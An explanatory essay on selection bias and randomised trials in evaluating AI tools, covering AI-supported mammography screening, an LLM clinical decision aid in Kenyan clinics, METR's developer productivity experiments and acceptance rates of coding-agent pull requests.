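A cancer that appears after a mammogram was cleared does not always mean the reader made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, and the radiologists found visible signs in only 37. A fair test of an AI therefore compares how often cancer later appears among the women it cleared with how often it appears among similar women whom radiologists cleared.

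That test requires long follow-up. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases* describes a Danish programme that found more cancers after it introduced AI, though a single radiologist still read the likely normal examinations. But some women had only 180 days of follow-up, far less than the usual gap between screenings. The median gap had also grown from 845 to 993 days, giving cancers almost five more months to grow and become easier to find.

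A service can get an earlier warning by having radiologists read a random sample of the examinations the AI cleared. The sample must be large because, if the AI misses one cancer per 1,000 examinations it clears, radiologists reading 3,000 of them will find about three, or fewer if they miss some too.

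## Trials that assign the AI at random

The corrections for Autopilot and Vara could adjust only for recorded factors, but random assignment also balances unrecorded ones. If a coin toss decides who gets the AI, difficulty can't influence the decision, so the causal diagram no longer has an arrow from difficulty to engagement. The groups with and without the AI then differ in their mix of conditions only by chance, and these differences shrink as more people or cases are assigned.

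Random assignment determines only who is given the AI, and people can still ignore it when a case looks hard. Researchers therefore compare the groups with every case kept in its assigned group, whether or not anyone used the AI. Trialists call this intention to treat.

### What happens when researchers drop the non-users

Suppose clinicians with access to an AI see 1,000 patients and clinicians without it see another 1,000. Each group has 600 easy cases and 400 hard ones. Clinicians make errors in 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and the AI has no effect on either rate. Clinicians with access use the AI for 80% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones.

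| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the AI | 600 | 400 | 110 | 11.0% |
| Access to the AI | 600 | 400 | 110 | 11.0% |
| Access, and used it | 480 | 120 | 48 | 8.0% |
| Access, but ignored it | 120 | 280 | 62 | 15.5% |

When all cases are compared as assigned, the error rate is 11% in both groups, which is the correct result for a useless tool. A researcher who dropped the 400 cases in which clinicians ignored the AI would compare 8% with 11% and report 27% fewer errors. The researcher could not drop the matching cases from the other group, because nobody there had an AI to ignore.

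Cases in which nobody used the tool dilute the result, as in the studies of cars fitted with driver assistance. If the AI prevented a quarter of the errors in the cases where clinicians used it, their group would have 98 errors instead of 110, only 11% fewer.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, an AI called Transpara scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the high-risk examinations (score 10) and one read the rest, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* also describes. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

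The table combines the screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the later count of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Brackets show 95% margins of error.

| | With AI | Standard reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
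| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

Using AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The main question was whether having a single reader for most women would mean missing more cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI pathway if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The margin of error ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial shows that the pathway is not much worse on this measure. It does not show that AI prevents interval cancers, although Lund's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

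Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but sensitivity counts finding a tumour as a success even if the tumour would never have caused harm. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet over two years doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may account for part of the difference. The rest must be tumours that the AI helped find earlier, or tumours that would never have caused harm. If most were early finds, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of MASAI's analyses were designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

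### Does MASAI confirm the German correction?

PRAIM's adjusted gain in cancers found was 17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%), and chance could easily explain the difference between that and MASAI's 29% (9% to 51%). MASAI's result fits the adjusted figure better than PRAIM's raw 8%. But the raw figure is also uncertain (roughly 0% to 16%), and given both margins, its difference from MASAI's result is at the edge of what chance could explain. MASAI is therefore weak evidence that the raw figure needed correcting, and weaker evidence that the correction was the right size.

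The two studies also tested different AI systems, used in different ways. In Germany, two radiologists still read every examination, and Vara's alerts prompted a second look. The Swedish trial used a different AI and dropped the second reader for most women. If Vara's true effect were 10%, the German correction would have been too large, and MASAI's results could not reveal the error.

The two studies agree less on the types of cancer found than on the totals. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, whereas more than half of PRAIM's extra cancers were DCIS. MASAI found 24% more invasive cancers (4% to 48%), while PRAIM's adjusted increase was 8% and might have been zero. These results are compatible, but any bias left in PRAIM's DCIS figure could partly explain why the totals agree.

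*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* lists another study without random assignment, in which detection rose by 17%. Such results make it more believable that AI-supported reading generally finds more cancers. To test PRAIM's correction, researchers could assign Vara at random at some German sites, let radiologists choose when to use it at others, and check whether the corrected result from the second group matches the result from the first.

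### An assistant that runs without being asked

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024, Penda introduced an assistant based on a large language model that gave feedback when a clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) attribute the limited use to clinicians having to interrupt a visit to ask for feedback.

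The next version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the notes whenever the clinician moves on from a field such as diagnosis or medication. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can ignore, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Because these checks are automatic, clinicians no longer choose which visits the AI reviews, which makes the tool easier to evaluate. They can still disregard its advice, but the record shows what it was.

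Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits on five-point scales. The two lowest scores counted as errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI, first month | Reduction with AI, following seven weeks |
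|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the later period, about 29% of visits with AI Consult had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% without it. About 49% of visits with AI Consult had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it. Adjusting for clinic, patient and the fact that each clinician saw many patients hardly changed the diagnosis and treatment results.

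The raters judged only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the measured improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The raters, who were doctors, also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between pairs of them was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily produce.

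### How often clinicians acted on the warnings

AI Consult also ran in the control group with its output hidden, so Penda could count how many visits in each group ended with a red warning unresolved. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were mostly not acting on them. After Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues, the share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group.

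Penda coached the whole AI group at once, so there was no uncoached group for testing whether coaching caused the larger error reductions after the first month. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% to 12.7%, but that change could be due to chance, and the reduction in investigation errors got smaller.

Korom and colleagues also compared only the visits that had drawn a red warning, and found 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool. This comparison reintroduces selection bias because clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid warnings. The share of their visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, while the control group stayed at 45–50%. The visits that still drew warnings in the AI group may therefore have been harder, which would make the tool look less useful than it was. Sorting visits by something the tool cannot change, such as the patient's age, avoids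 this problem.

### A later trial with patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult again at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. It counted a treatment as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

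Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result even though the trial was randomised. The trial randomised officers rather than patients, and with about three officers per group at each clinic, the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. The raw comparison therefore also reflects any difference in failure rates between clinics.

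Assigning individual patients would have balanced the clinics better, but officers would have used what they learned from the AI in visits without it. Assigning officers separately within each clinic, as in the earlier Penda study, is a good compromise.

The as-assigned analysis left out 306 patients who saw officers from both groups and 254 who saw several officers from the same group. These patients may have been more complicated than most, but the 254 were split almost evenly between the two groups, so leaving them out probably did little harm.

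An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Notes again improved with AI. The best estimate for patients was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

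### Randomising a prompt to use the tool

Nobody can force a driver to switch on driver assistance or a doctor to take advice. An encouragement design leaves the choice to them and assigns only a prompt at random, such as a reminder or a short training session. Researchers first compare everyone who got the prompt with everyone who did not, and then divide by the difference in use:

effect of use = (outcome with prompt − outcome without) / (share using with prompt − share using without)

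Suppose the invented clinicians all have access to an AI that, as before, prevents a quarter of errors in the cases where they use it. When prompted, they use it in 600 of 1,000 cases, as before, and make 98 errors. Without a prompt, they use it half as often on both easy and hard cases and make 104 errors. The prompt lowers the error rate by 0.6 percentage points and raises use by 30 points, so the estimate is that using the AI lowers the error rate by 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 points. This matches the true effect in the 300 cases where they used the AI only because of the prompt, since it cut the error rate there from 8% to 6%.

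Besides random assignment of the prompt, the method makes four assumptions:

- The prompt must change how much people use the tool. If it barely does, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies every chance difference.
- It must affect outcomes only by changing use. If the reminder also made clinicians more careful and so prevented another three errors, the formula would give 3 points instead of 2. Penda's coaching could well fail this test.
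- It must not make anyone use the tool less. Some people do the opposite of what a reminder suggests, and their cases would distort the average.
- One person's use must not change another person's results. A Penda clinician said that better notes had had a "ripple effect on non users of AI", which would shrink the measured difference.

A trial that randomises a prompt to use the AI measures the AI's effect only in cases where the prompt changed whether someone used it, not among people who would use it anyway or those who never would. If the prompt raises use by 30 percentage points, the trial needs about 11 times as many cases as one in which everybody follows the assignment. A carmaker could randomise a dashboard message suggesting Autopilot, but crashes are so rare that the trial would need an enormous fleet.

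### Cost, rare harms and software updates

MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its researchers published the interval-cancer result in January 2026. If the 12% reduction in interval cancers is real, a trial would need about 580,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, for a four-in-five chance of confirming it. In the Kenyan trial, the AI cost four US cents per patient, but the researchers also had to pay for follow-up calls on days 3 and 14 and for six family doctors to judge the outcomes.

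Withholding a tool can also put patients at risk. In the first Penda study, a young adult in the control group died after a visit for chest pain in which the hidden AI had raised several red warnings. Reviewers thought following the warnings might have prevented the lapse in care. An infant in the AI group also died despite red warnings, but this was early in the rollout, when the warnings did not appear reliably.

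Trials of this size provide little evidence about rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious adverse event to the AI among about 4,700 patients. If no events occur in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is one in 1,600. At that rate, there would be about 250 serious events in the 400,000 visits Penda handles each year. The trial recorded 33 hospitalisations and deaths in total. Two outside academics ran simulations based on the early results and found that detecting a modest difference in such events would take far more patients, for example over 100,000.

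The tool may also change before the results are published. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 was available to clinics from December 2024, about a year before the interval-cancer result appeared. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The old version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the new one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more of these cancers to two readers, while raising the share of all examinations read twice only from 10.1% to 10.7%. The share of interval cancers given the top score stayed at about 45%, so there is no sign that the new version would catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss.

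Penda built AI Consult on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released stronger models by the time the first study appeared in July 2025. Penda could test a newer model by giving it to a random half of its clinicians while the others keep the old one. This would measure the effect of the update without taking the assistant away from anyone.

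## METR's developer experiments and the tasks that were withheld

Random assignment balances only the cases that enter a study, so it can't correct for those that people withhold. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem when studying how much AI speeds up programmers. By its second experiment, many participants were withholding tasks they would hate to do without AI. AI probably saved the most time on those tasks, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is.

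### A coin toss for each task

For its first experiment, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. One participant, Domenic, who maintains a browser engine written in JavaScript, listed 19 tasks of up to two hours each and could use AI on nine of them.

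Fixing the tasks in advance prevents the common error of mistaking more lines of code or more finished pieces of work for higher productivity. Developers with AI may write longer code or split a job into more pieces without achieving anything extra.

The main estimate comes from a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. Among tasks with the same forecast, AI changes the time by e^β − 1, and by this measure tasks took 19% longer with AI (margin of error 2% to 39%). The plain averages differed by 34%, partly because random assignment happened to put harder tasks in the AI group.

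This compares tasks by whether they were assigned to allow AI, regardless of whether developers used it. Developers did not use AI in about one in six of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers checked.

The result applies to tools from early 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR considered this gap between belief and measurement a more reliable finding than the slowdown. The gap also matters for the second experiment, because developers chose which tasks to submit based on how much time they believed AI would save.

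Becker and colleagues had already noted that people who rely heavily on AI might not volunteer. After the study, one participant said they would be unlikely to join another because they did not want to give up AI on half of their work.

### The second experiment

METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and a wider range of projects. According to METR (2026), the data cover 57 developers, 143 repositories (code collections) and more than 800 tasks. The developers' pay fell to $50 an hour.

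| | Developers | Change in time when developers could use AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later ranges include zero, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups. The shift from +19% is larger than chance would usually produce, but the participants, projects and pay had changed along with the tools. The ten returning developers were also the ones still willing to do half their tasks without AI.

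In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues wrote in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR's new data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the data as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not claimed.

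The developers who took part had become more selective about the tasks they submitted. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

### How the pay cut and better AI worked together

A simple model shows why the tasks with the largest savings go missing first. Suppose a developer will do a task anyway and is deciding whether to submit it. It takes a hours with AI and b hours without. The study pays P dollars an hour, and the developer values an hour of their own time at v dollars. Submitting the task brings pay for either a or b hours, with equal chances, but also a one-in-two chance of having to work b − a extra hours. The expected gain is

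P × (a + b) / 2 − v × (b − a) / 2

so submitting is worthwhile only if v is below P × (a + b) / (b − a).

For the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, the limit is $61 an hour when the study pays $50 an hour, and $183 when it pays $150. For a task that takes two hours with AI and two and a half without it, the limit is $450 even at the lower rate. A developer who values an hour at $100 would therefore submit the second task at either rate, but the first only at the higher rate.

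METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut contributed. In the model, each factor makes the other's effect worse. Money was only part of the reason, since one developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

Developers who thought AI was useless had no similar reason to stay away, since they could ignore it on tasks where it was allowed and lose nothing. This is a good reason to expect the missing developers and tasks to be mostly those with large time savings from AI.

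### Working out the bias

Write w for the share of work that developers withheld, measured by the hours it would take without AI. Write s for the change in time on the submitted tasks and h for the change on the withheld ones. Then

true change = (1 − w) × s + w × h

METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, not the share of work withheld (w). If 40% of developers each withheld a fifth of their work, w would be 8%. The table shows results under several assumptions. These results are approximate because METR's regression weights tasks equally rather than by hours.

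| Assumption about the withheld work | w | h | New developers (measured −4%) | Returning developers (measured −18%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little, and AI halves the time | 8% | −50% | −8% | −21% |
| A lot, and AI halves the time | 30% | −50% | −18% | −28% |
| A lot, all like the 20-hour job | 30% | −90% | −30% | −40% |
| A lot, and AI slows it down as in early 2025 | 30% | +19% | +3% | −7% |

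For new developers, the second row is 0.7 × (−4%) + 0.3 × (−50%) = −17.8%. Most of that comes from the assumption rather than the data. The experiment has no times for withheld tasks, with or without AI, so there is no overlap, and another year of the experiment with the same kinds of task would not fix that.

AI cannot save more than all of the time on a task, so with 30% of work withheld, the true reduction in time for new developers could not exceed about 33%. A slowdown has no such limit, because a task can take any amount longer with AI.

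As the last row shows, METR's argument that the measured saving is a lower bound holds only if AI saves more time on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones. Even then, it is a lower bound only with respect to bias, because chance could still have made the measured saving too large. Both margins of error include the possibility that AI made the submitted tasks 9% slower.

### Could developers tell which tasks AI would speed up?

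Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time, but developers' expectations in early 2025 had been badly wrong. If they were only guessing, AI might save no more time on the withheld tasks than on the rest.

TFD's independent analysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), suggests that the developers' predictions were somewhat better than guesses. It estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This supports METR's inference only weakly. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no margins of error.

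TFD also estimated each developer's saving separately, using a model that pulls extreme results towards the average. The largest was 25%. As a rough exercise, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the sample. This raised the estimated overall saving to about 20%.

That exercise probably overestimates the number of missing tasks, since METR thinks selection affected only a minority of tasks. But it may underestimate the time AI would save on each missing one. AI saves 90% of the time on the job that takes two hours instead of 20, which is far more than TFD's estimate for any developer in the sample.

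### Tasks that nobody finished

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. Unlike withholding tasks, this happens after the coin toss that decides whether AI is allowed, so the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable.

Suppose AI cuts the time of every task by 25%. In each group, 80 tasks would take two hours without AI and 20 would take ten hours. The average is 3.6 hours without AI and 2.7 with it. If developers working without AI give up on half of the ten-hour tasks, the average for the tasks they finish falls to 2.9 hours, and AI seems to save only about 7%.

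METR's adjustment for forecasts removes part of this bias, because developers could foresee that some tasks would be long, but it cannot remove the part from tasks that turned out harder than expected. A full comparison of tasks as assigned would need times for tasks that nobody finished.

This had hardly mattered in early 2025. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and the slowdown was 21% among those who finished everything. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the task proved too hard, but Becker and colleagues found no sign that the ban on AI was the reason.

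### Time saved and value gained

Withheld and unfinished tasks both make AI look less useful than it is, but other problems could bias the results in either direction. Some developers did unrelated work while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Their estimates would make AI look too slow if they counted all the waiting time, or too fast if they left out the minutes they spent checking on the agent. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. If they did less testing with AI, they might later have to spend some of the time they saved on fixing the code.

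Even a correct figure for time saved could be a poor guide to productivity, because people choose different work when they have AI. In an example from METR's (2026) note on task substitution, a programmer writes four documents and four code changes a day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for each code change, and the programmer writes four documents and eight code changes a day.

The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50%. If the programmer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. For example, if value is the square root of the product of documents and changes, the gain is 41%.

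The gap between time saved and value added can be much wider when people do a task only because AI makes it so quick. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", and a typical example is an unnecessary dashboard. Some of the tasks withheld from the experiment may have been Cadillac tasks, where AI saves an enormous amount of time but adds little value. The measured result is therefore probably a lower bound on the time AI saves across developers' present work, but not necessarily on the value it adds.

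### METR's alternatives and what they give up

One remedy is to give everyone the same task, so that participants have nothing to withhold. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) did this by asking programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Those with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues objected that such a task is unlike most programming and probably resembles much of what the AI saw in training.

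METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant worked with AI, so few people would have a strong reason to refuse to take part. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the pilot compares two AIs on one task and does not measure how much either helps compared with working without AI.

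METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either always or never with AI. Developers would then have no reason to withhold individual tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, but more people might decline to join because they could have to work without AI for the whole experiment. The experiment would also be less precise. With 800 tasks from 57 developers, each developer contributes about 14. If a tenth of the variation in task times came from differences between developers, the 800 tasks would give about as much information as 350 independent ones.

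People might be more likely to follow the rules in shorter, more intensive experiments, especially if they were paid better. In the model above, developers always submit a task if they are paid what they think their time is worth. Someone who values an hour at $100 would submit the 20-hour job for anything above $82 an hour. That job would cost the study over $1,600 whenever the coin flip ruled out AI, and it might be too long for a short study.

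Observational data don't require people to work without AI, but they bring back ordinary selective engagement. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings factor ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

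These records include only tasks that people chose to do with AI, so their bias runs opposite to the experiment's. They also exclude meetings and other work. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive over the day. METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the gain for these seven people. However, the person with the largest time saving often ran several agents at once, and an experiment that assigns small tasks one at a time may miss that benefit.

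Surveys can cover all of a person's work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the survey also has a selection problem. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how much the developers in the first experiment had overestimated how much AI helped them.

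METR also tests AI models directly, as in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Participants cannot withhold tasks from such tests, but the results do not show how much faster people work with the models.

### Estimates for a whole company

An estimate based on a company's total output includes tasks its staff would never have submitted to an experiment. Thomas Kwa of METR made such an estimate from Anthropic's report that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that their output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa (2026) settled on about 2.5, though others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

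The weak point is that eight times the code may not mean eight times the useful code. In METR's first experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa found that correcting for extra length near the middle of that range would lower his estimate to about 2.

Later in the year, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings: the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. There was no comparison group without AI, so the accuracy of that share depends on how well METR could rule out other causes. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic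 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

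## Code changes written by coding agents and by people

METR had to pay developers for its data, but programmers also leave a public record of their work with AI. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request. Other people can comment on the change, and someone then merges it into the project or closes the request without merging. Coding agents, which edit files and run tests with little supervision, now write pull requests too. Many agents leave a mark that researchers can search for, such as a bot's account name or a line crediting the agent.

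Most studies measure acceptance, the share of pull requests that projects merge. Some also examine how quickly later changes remove the new code, how often it causes bugs, or whether it weakens security.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality because many people can merge their own work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 358 performance fixes, projects merged 40% of the agents' fixes and 79% of the human ones. Among fixes that a third party had approved, the rates were 95% and 94%. Some merges also involve very little checking. Russo's *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that more than half of merged agent changes were merged within six minutes.

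### The public datasets

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, the first large collection of pull requests written by coding agents. It contained 456,535 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The version described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) has 932,791. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 from projects that more than 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked). *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared the closed pull requests in this subset with pull requests written by people.

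*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same people wrote without it in the same projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 changes to files that set up servers, networks and permissions. It uses "disclosed" for an agent identified in the pull request and "silent" for one identified only in the commits.

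| Comparison | Agent changes | Human changes | Agents' acceptance | Human acceptance | Median lines changed, agents / people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, projects with 500 or more stars | 7,122 | 6,618 | 61% | 83% | |
| Pham and Ghaleb | 31,268 | 6,135 | 77% | 83% | 90 / 88 |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 567 | 567 | 84% | 91% | 48 / 24 (added lines only) |
| Barrak and colleagues, disclosed agents | 10,779 | 199,343 | 76% | 79% | 247 / 71 |
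| Barrak and colleagues, silent agents | 27,842 | 199,343 | 87% | 79% | 302 / 71 |

The first row leaves requests that were still open out of the acceptance rates, to match the second.

The human acceptance rate also depends on identifying ordinary bots, which mostly update the outside software a project relies on. Barrak and colleagues found 111,192 changes made by such bots. Projects merged only 52% of them, mainly because newer updates replaced older ones. Counting these bots as people would have lowered the human acceptance rate from 79% to 69%, making even the disclosed agents look better than people.

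### Which attempts reach a reviewer

People choose which tasks to give a coding agent. In a hand-sorted sample of merged changes, Watanabe and colleagues found that 19% of the Claude Code changes involved tests, compared with 5% of the human ones. Documentation (22% against 14%) and tidying existing code (25% against 15%) were also more common in the Claude Code changes. Bug fixes made up 31% of the changes in both groups.

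People also choose which of an agent's attempts others see. Russo explains that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them, so the developer can delete a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts, and some of their unfinished work is public. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 528 Copilot pull requests with no human co-author. More than half were labelled as work in progress, and projects had merged 6% of the 528.

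In Barrak and colleagues' data, projects merged 70.3% of Copilot's changes when the agent opened the pull request and 86.6% when a developer submitted Copilot's work. Developers discarding bad attempts could explain the whole difference. If 70.3 of every 100 attempts were good enough to merge, discarding about 19 of the bad ones would raise the rate to 86.6%. Developers may also have repaired some of the code, or used Copilot in projects that accept more changes.

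People delete their own bad drafts too, so comparing Copilot's public attempts with finished human work is unfair to Copilot.

### Putting agents and people on the same mix of tasks

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents' changes of each type were accepted, based on 7,156 closed pull requests that someone other than their author had reviewed or commented on. The shares below come from Li and colleagues' 2025 data.

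| Type of change | Share of human changes | Share of agent changes | Agents' acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New features | 29% | 32% | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 27% | 30% | 66.0% |
| Chores, such as updating version numbers | 13% | 4% | 84.0% |
| Build settings | 9% | 2% | 72.5% |
| Documentation | 8% | 15% | 82.1% |
| Restructuring code | 6% | 8% | 71.2% |
| Tests | 3% | 6% | 61.5% |
| Style, performance and automated checks | 4% | 3% | 55–78% |

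Agents' overall acceptance rate in this sample was 69.3%. Directly standardising it to the human mix of categories, leaving out the 1.7% of human changes that fit no category, raises it to 70.5%. The gap with Pham and Ghaleb's human rate of 82.8% then narrows from 13.5 points to 12.3.

The correction is small and favours the agents. Agents do more of the documentation work, which projects usually accept, but people do most of the chores, which projects accept even more often. The remaining 12-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the difference in performance, because the human sample includes requests that nobody reviewed and comes from different projects.

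A type of work can also be easier than usual for an agent but not for people. Li and colleagues found that projects accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 65.3% of all its changes. Projects accepted 76.5% of people's documentation changes and 76.8% of all their changes.

Acceptance rates for agents and people still differ widely within a single type of work. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) reports that, among changes meant to make software faster, 54.4% of agents' changes were accepted, compared with 73.3% of people's.

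### The project matters more than the task

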